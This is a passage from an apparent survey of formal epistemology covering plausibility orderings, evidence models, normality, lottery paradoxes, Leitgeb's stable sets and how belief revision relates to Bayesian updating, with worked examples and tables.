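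Neither theorem includes the other. In one of Pacuit and Yang's examples, each value is a pair of probabilities, as if the agents used two probability measures at once. This structure has a suitable multiplication, but the plausibility of an event is (1/2, 1/2) given the first agent's belief in it and (1/4, 2/3) given the second agent's. Neither pair is at least as great as the other, so the comparison condition fails. The example also points to a limit of both theorems, which bound the difference between two posteriors only where that difference exists, because incomparable values have no difference.

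Pacuit and Yang say their theorems cover order models of belief. Agents with plausibility orderings have a common prior when their orderings all come from one shared ordering of all the states, which each agent's information divides into cells. We can prove directly that two such agents, Alice and Bob, cannot have common belief that Alice believes φ and Bob does not.

Suppose they could, and let Z be the set of states where this is common belief. Let A be the union of Alice's cells in which she believes Z. The most plausible states of A lie in Z, and since A contains Z, they are exactly the most plausible states of Z. The same is true of the union B of Bob's cells in which he believes Z, so A and B have the same most plausible states. Alice believes φ in each of her cells in A, so φ is true at all these states. But they include all the most plausible states of at least one of Bob's cells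 in B, and since he does not believe φ there, φ is false at one of them, which is a contradiction.

Alice and Bob disagree after his lie, even though their orderings come from a shared one, since Alice's ordering t₁ < h₀ < t₀ < h₁ also ranks the states within each of Bob's cells as he does. This is consistent with the theorem because Alice thinks that Bob agrees with her, so their disagreement is not common belief. If instead neither had looked at the covered coin, and Alice openly expected heads while Bob openly expected tails, their disagreement would be common belief, and no shared ordering could have produced both opinions.

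## Where the ordering comes from

If Alice openly expects the covered coin to lie heads up and Bob openly expects tails, they rank the same two states in opposite orders, and nothing in a plausibility model makes either ranking wrong. Whether one of them could be mistaken about plausibility depends on what "more plausible" means. An ordering might record an agent's dispositions to believe, summarise the agent's evidence, rank states by how normal they are, or come from probabilities.

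### Dispositions to believe

Baltag and Smets, in their chapter in Bonanno and colleagues, treat the ordering as only a record of the agent's answers to the "s or t" question, which makes it a special case of conditional belief. They call a conditional belief a "doxastic predisposition", a plan for what to believe on learning something. On this view, neither Alice nor Bob can be wrong about plausibility, although one of them is wrong about the coin.

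One objection is that such an ordering explains nothing. Suppose Ann learns that the coin in the drawer does not lie tails up, and concludes that it lies heads up rather than that a thief has taken it. The proposed explanation is that heads is more plausible than theft in her ordering. But this only means that she would believe heads if told that it was either heads or theft, which is what we wanted to explain.

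The complaint that the ordering merely redescribes Ann's beliefs is right when there are only two states. With more states, the ordering constrains what she can believe. Ten states form 45 pairs, and Ann's answers about those pairs determine what she would believe on learning any of 1,023 propositions, one for each non-empty set of states. If she chose s over t and s over u, but chose t when offered all three, no ordering would fit her. The model can therefore be false of her, so it is more than a redescription. Economists defend utility functions in much the same way, as summaries of what a person would choose.

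Baltag and Smets also answer the objection that their approach tacitly relies on a numerical scale, since every well-preorder corresponds to some assignment of ordinal numbers to states. They reply that their rule for changing the ordering does not use the numbers, and that each requirement on the ordering can be justified in terms of conditional beliefs alone. For example, the requirement that every non-empty set P has most plausible members extends the question about two states to any condition, since those members determine everything the agent would believe on learning P.

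As the cases of lucky belief showed, though, such an ordering leaves out the agent's reasons. The other three accounts try to supply them.

### Evidence

In van Benthem, Fernández-Duque and Pacuit (2018), *Evidence and plausibility in neighborhood structures*, a piece of evidence is a non-empty set of states, those that fit it. Pieces may contradict each other, and a piece may exclude the actual state. The set of all states always counts as evidence. The evidence then determines the ordering:

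s ≤ t if and only if every piece of evidence that contains t also contains s.

(The paper has the order the other way round, with the most plausible states maximal.)

The definition can produce the partial ordering that Ann had when her friend failed to arrive. Suppose a guard tells her that the train is either late or cancelled, a passenger tells her that it is late, and the friend's flatmate writes that the friend has forgotten. A late train is more plausible than a cancelled one, because every piece of evidence that contains the cancelled train also contains the late one, and the passenger's report contains only the late one. Forgetting is incomparable with both, because the guard's report contains both of them but not forgetting, while the flatmate's message contains only forgetting.

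Ann forms beliefs by combining her evidence as far as she can. A scenario is a collection of pieces of evidence of which any finite number can be true together. It must also be maximal, meaning that adding any other piece of her evidence would break this condition. She believes φ when, for every scenario, φ is true at every state that fits all the evidence in it. Ann has two scenarios. One contains the guard's and the passenger's reports and leaves a late train as the only explanation. The other contains the flatmate's message and leaves forgetting as the only explanation. So she believes that the train was not cancelled, and she has no view about which of the other two explanations is right.

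Late and forgotten are also her most plausible states, in the sense that no state is strictly more plausible than either. Van Benthem and colleagues prove that this agreement holds whenever the agent has the same evidence at every state and each piece of evidence contains a state that the agent's beliefs leave open. Finite models always meet the second condition, but infinite ones may not. Suppose that for every n Ann has evidence that a written number is at least n. Any finite number of these pieces can be true together, so a single scenario contains them all, but no number satisfies all of them. She therefore believes everything. Her evidence gives the endless ordering in which larger numbers are always more plausible, and defining belief as truth at the most plausible states also failed for that ordering.

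When some states are incomparable, safe belief needs a more careful definition than truth at every state at least as plausible as the actual one. A belief can meet this condition and still not survive true news, as in Abe's partial ordering. A proposition can even meet it without being believed. If Ann's friend has forgotten, no other state is at least as plausible as the actual one, so "my friend has forgotten" would be a safe belief of Ann's under this definition, although she does not believe it.

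When a plausibility ordering leaves some states incomparable, van Benthem and colleagues interpret safe belief as truth at every state that is not strictly less plausible than the actual one, including the incomparable states. In finite models, safe beliefs are then again the beliefs that survive any true new information, by the same argument as for connected orderings.

Under this definition, Ann's belief that the train was not cancelled is safe if the train is late, since a cancelled train is strictly less plausible. If her friend has forgotten, the belief is true but unsafe, and the true news that the train is not late would overturn it. A piece of evidence is reliable if it contains the actual state. Equivalently, then, a belief is safe when it both follows from all the reliable evidence taken together and is true at every state in every unreliable piece. Ann cannot check this condition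 herself, because she does not know which pieces are reliable.

The account has trouble with the weight of evidence. In any finite model, an agent with some evidence for φ never believes that φ is false, because at least one scenario includes that evidence. If a hundred passengers tell Ann that the train is late and one flatmate says that her friend has forgotten, she still cannot believe that the train is late. The model represents the hundred reports as the same set of states, so they count once. Van Benthem and colleagues reply that their setting could represent sources and the agent's trust in them, though they do not develop this. It would help, but much of the ordering would then come from the degrees of trust, which would themselves need explaining.

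### Normality

Jeremy Goodman and Bernhard Salow base the ordering on how normal states are. On their view, an agent can know that a possibility is not actual if it is sufficiently less normal than the actual state. The referee usually leaves the coin heads up, so heads is more normal than tails. If he had no such habit and Alice merely had a hunch, the two states would be equally normal. Using normality removes the groundless rankings that turned lucky guesses into defeasible knowledge in the formal version of Gettier's case. An agent can also be wrong about the ordering, because normality depends on how the world works and not on what she is inclined to believe.

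*Knowledge from Probability* (2021), by the same two authors, points out that its models handle repeated revision, which Grove's do not. Each discovery removes states from the agent's evidence but doesn't change how the states are ranked by normality, so a second discovery can be handled in the same way as the first. This works because an agent in these models can discover only truths. When Ann reads a mistaken notice on the library's website, she discovers that the website announces a closure, not that the library is closed.

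The word "sufficiently" distinguishes this account from belief as truth at the most plausible states. Suppose someone will flip a fair coin until it lands heads. The most probable outcome is heads on the first flip, so an agent who ranked outcomes by probability and believed what is true in the most probable one would believe that the first flip will land heads, which has a probability of one half. In Goodman and Salow (2023), *Belief Revision from Probability*, the agent instead leaves an outcome open unless the more probable outcomes have a total probability that reaches a threshold. With a threshold of 0.99, she believes that heads will come within seven flips.

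Now she sees the first flip land tails. She repeats the calculation and believes that heads will come within the next seven flips, so by the eighth flip overall. She has given up her belief that it would come by the seventh, although a tail on the first flip was compatible with everything she believed. This violates Vacuity, but Goodman and Salow think it is the right response. No plausibility ordering can reproduce it. At the start she leaves open that the first heads will come on the second flip but not that it will come on the eighth, so the second would have to be strictly more plausible. After one tail she leaves both open, so the two would have to be equally plausible.

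Normality needs explaining, because a run of a hundred heads seems abnormal yet is exactly as probable as any other sequence of a hundred fair coin flips. Goodman and Salow reduce normality to probability relative to a question. If the question is how many heads there will be, the agent can believe that there won't be more than ninety, since that is very improbable. If the question is what the exact sequence will be, all the answers are equally probable and she has no beliefs beyond her evidence. They think that the relevant question is typically the one under discussion when we describe what somebody believes. But this makes normality an intermediate step between probability and belief, and it makes belief depend on how one divides up the possibilities.

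### High probability and the lottery

Plausibility orderings cannot in general represent the beliefs of an agent who believes whatever is probable enough, though this is the simplest way to get beliefs from probabilities. The reason is that she may believe two propositions and not their conjunction, as the earlier example of three equally probable states showed. Suppose those states are the possible winners of a fair lottery with three tickets, and the threshold is 0.6. The agent then believes of each ticket that it will lose, which has probability 2/3, although the probability that all three lose is 0.

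An agent with a plausibility ordering ignores all but the most plausible states, whatever the proposition, and believes what is true at all the remaining states. If P and Q are each true at all of those states, so is "P and Q", so belief is closed under conjunction. If belief is high probability instead, she can ignore different states for different propositions. She ignores the state where the first ticket wins when she considers the first ticket, and the state where the second wins when she considers the second. Each ignored state has a small probability, but together they include every state. An agent with an ordering who believed that each ticket would lose would have to ignore all three states at once, leaving no most plausible state, which well-foundedness rules out.

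Raising the threshold does not avoid the problem, because a larger lottery recreates it. Baltag and Smets (2008), in *Probabilistic dynamic belief revision*, use a thousand tickets, each with a probability of 0.999 of losing, and observe that the argument works for every threshold below 1. They conclude that, if belief is closed under conjunction, believing something must mean giving it probability 1.

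### Conditional probability as basic

This creates a difficulty for learning, because an agent who gives P probability 1 gives not-P probability 0, and Bayes' rule does not apply if she then learns that P is false. Baltag and Smets therefore follow Karl Popper and Alfréd Rényi and take conditional probability as basic. A function μ(A | B) on a finite set of states has to satisfy three laws:

- μ(A | A) = 1.
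- If A and B exclude each other and C is not empty, μ(A or B | C) = μ(A | C) + μ(B | C).
- μ(A and B | C) = μ(A | B and C) · μ(B | C).

An agent believes Q conditional on P when the agent's conditional probability μ(Q | P) is 1. A state s is strictly more plausible than t when s has probability 1 given that the state is s or t. The resulting ordering is reflexive and transitive, and any two states are comparable.

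In one example, Charles has been alone with a box containing a million dollars, which he could take or leave. Alice and Bob are certain that he took it. The state where he left it has probability 0 but is still in the model, and if they open the box and find the money, they will give that state probability 1. If they had given the theft a probability of only 0.99, the two states would be equally plausible, and Alice and Bob would not believe that he took the money. The ordering therefore sorts states into layers. An agent ranks one state below another only if the agent gives it probability 0 on the condition that one of the two is the actual state. The odds between states in the same layer, however long, don't affect the ordering.

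The main objection is that almost nothing then counts as belief. If the referee leaves the coin heads up 99 times in 100, and Alice knows this, she still has no belief about which side is up. A defender can adopt Stalnaker's reading of belief as subjective certainty, but then the ordering again cannot represent ordinary expectations.

### Leitgeb's stable sets

Hannes Leitgeb wants belief to be closed under conjunction without requiring certainty. His proposal, which Mierzewski (2025) sets out in *Probabilistically stable revision and comparative probability*, uses stable sets of states. A set X is stable for a threshold t if its probability remains above t after the agent learns any proposition that is compatible with X and has positive probability.

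If the threshold is one half and every state has positive probability, X is stable exactly when each of its states is more probable than all the states outside X put together. The news that lowers the probability of X most rules out every state in X except one, s, and no state outside X. After this news, X has more than half of the probability exactly when s is more probable than all the states outside X put together. Any other news compatible with X leaves X at least as probable as some news of this kind does.

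Let states a, b and c have probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

| Set X | Least probable state in X | Everything outside X | Stable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| {a} | 0.6 | 0.4 | yes |
| {b} | 0.3 | 0.7 | no |
| {c} | 0.1 | 0.9 | no |
| {a, b} | 0.3 | 0.1 | yes |
| {a, c} | 0.1 | 0.3 | no |
| {b, c} | 0.1 | 0.6 | no |
| {a, b, c} | 0.1 | 0 | yes |

The stable sets {a}, {a, b} and {a, b, c} are nested, so they form a system of spheres like Grove's, and the ordering is a < b < c. Any two stable sets are nested. Suppose X and Y were stable sets and neither contained the other. Then some state s would be in X but not Y, and some state t would be in Y but not X. Because X is stable, s would be more probable than t, and because Y is stable, t would be more probable than s, which is a contradiction.

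Under Leitgeb's stability rule, the agent believes whatever follows from the smallest stable set, so here she believes a. Every proposition true at a has a probability of at least 0.6, and every other proposition has at most 0.4. The propositions with probability at least 0.6 are therefore exactly those true at the most plausible state, so high probability is closed under conjunction here. This works because the threshold depends on how the probability is distributed.

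In the fair lottery, no threshold below 1 works. A set of one ticket is not stable, because that ticket has probability 1/3 and the others together have 2/3. A set of two is not stable either, because each ticket in it is only as probable as the one left out, and a tie is not enough. Only the set of all three states is stable, so the agent believes only what is certain. The same holds for a fair lottery of any size, because each ticket left out is as probable as each ticket kept in. Many people will welcome this result, since it is odd to believe outright that a particular ticket will lose.

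But suppose a, b and c are the three tickets in an unfair lottery. The probabilities are the same as in the table, so the agent believes that ticket a will win, on the basis of a 60 per cent chance. Staffel (2016) raises this kind of problem. If it is irrational to believe such lottery propositions outright, or to believe things on purely statistical evidence, a defender of the stability theory has to add these constraints to it. She argues that the additions leave the theory "explanatorily idle". She also doubts that any purely formal theory, which ignores what a belief is about, could account for the constraints.

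### How finely to divide the states

Stability depends on which states the modeller distinguishes. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin unrelated to a, b or c. If the model includes the result, each state splits into two equally probable ones, and the test compares these smaller probabilities with the same total outside the set.

| Irrelevant tosses included | Each a-state | Each b-state | Each c-state | Smallest stable set | The agent believes |
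|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | the a-state | a |
| one | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.05 | all a- and b-states | "a or b" |
| two | 0.15 | 0.075 | 0.025 | all states | nothing uncertain |

With one toss, each a-state has probability 0.3, which is less than the 0.4 outside {a}, so {a} is no longer stable. With two, each b-state has 0.075, which is less than the probability of c, so {a, b} is no longer stable either. The agent has learned nothing and her probabilities for a, b and c are unchanged, but she has lost all her beliefs about them.

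A defender of the stability theory can reply that belief is always relative to a question, and that the tosses do not belong to the question of whether a, b or c is actual. Goodman and Salow accept this relativity for their own account, so they cannot object to it as such. But their account is less fragile, because on the stability theory even irrelevant distinctions can change what the agent believes. On their account, an irrelevant toss splits every state into two equally probable ones, which changes neither the order of the states by probability nor the total probability of the states above any given one, so the agent's beliefs stay the same.

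### Revising beliefs and updating probabilities

An agent with both probabilities and beliefs can respond to news in two ways. She can form beliefs from her probabilities and then revise those beliefs, or she can condition her probabilities on the news and then form beliefs. Hanti Lin and Kevin Kelly say that a revision method tracks Bayesian updating if both routes always lead to the same beliefs. Mierzewski reports that Lin and Kelly proved that no sensible rule for forming beliefs from probabilities lets AGM revision track Bayesian updating.

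The stability rule can violate Inclusion. Let a, b and c now have probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. Only the set of all three is stable, so the agent believes only what is certain. She then learns that c is false. Conditioning raises a to about 0.57 and b to about 0.43, so {a} is stable and she believes a. The news was compatible with everything she believed, so by Inclusion she should believe only what follows from it, which is "a or b".

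No plausibility ordering would give her these beliefs. She believes a on learning "a or b" and also on learning "a or c", so a would have to be more plausible than both b and c. Then she would have believed a from the start, but she did not. Mierzewski shows that revision by stable sets still obeys rational monotonicity, so she never drops a belief on learning something compatible with her beliefs. Stable-set revision violates the principle that if one would believe something on learning P, and also on learning Q, one would believe it on learning "P or Q". Mierzewski characterises this kind of revision without an ordering, using conditions that encode some of the structure of probability.

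Lin and Kelly reject both the stability rule and the AGM postulates. On their theory, an agent rules out a state when some other state is more than a fixed number of times as probable. Conditioning does not change the ratios between the remaining states, so the two routes agree. If states a, b and c have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the fixed number is 2, the agent rules out c, since a is 2.5 times as probable, and keeps a and b. If she then learns that a is false, she no longer rules out c, because b is only 1.5 times as probable. She has given up "not c" on learning something compatible with her beliefs, just as Ann gave up her belief that the train was not cancelled on learning that it was not late.

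Goodman and Salow object that this theory allows belief in very improbable things. Suppose a deck is 90 per cent likely to be an ordinary one and 10 per cent likely to consist of 52 aces of spades, and you are about to draw a card. If the states specify both the deck and the card, the trick deck is a single state with probability 0.1, while each of the 52 states with an ordinary deck has a probability of about 0.017. The trick-deck state is more than five times as probable as any other, so with 5 as the fixed number you should believe that the deck is the trick one, although this is only 10 per cent likely. Asking only whether the deck is ordinary avoids this problem, but evidence can then change the ratio between the probabilities of the two answers without ruling either out, and the theory loses several of its laws. If you draw the ace of spades, the trick deck becomes about 85 per cent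 likely. On Goodman and Salow's own account, with a threshold of 0.85, you go from believing that the deck is ordinary to believing that it is not, even though an ordinary deck could have produced the card.

Leitgeb prefers to weaken his rule, so that the agent's strongest belief must be a stable set but need not be the smallest one. When the agent with probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 learns that c is false, her strongest belief can then be "a or b", as the AGM postulates require. AGM revision with the spheres of stable sets always yields a set that is stable after conditioning. But the agent's probabilities no longer determine what she believes, and the probability that suffices for belief may have to change when she learns something new. Mierzewski doubts that there is any reason for this change unless one already accepts the AGM postulates.

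In earlier work he reconciled the stability rule with AGM revision differently. An AGM agent behaves like a Bayesian who replaces her probabilities with the most evenly spread ones that fit her beliefs. In the example she believes nothing uncertain, so she treats a, b and c as equally probable. When she learns that c is false, she gives a and b one half each and favors neither. Her ordering ranks the three states equally, so it does not record that a was slightly more probable than b or c, a difference that would have led her to believe a.
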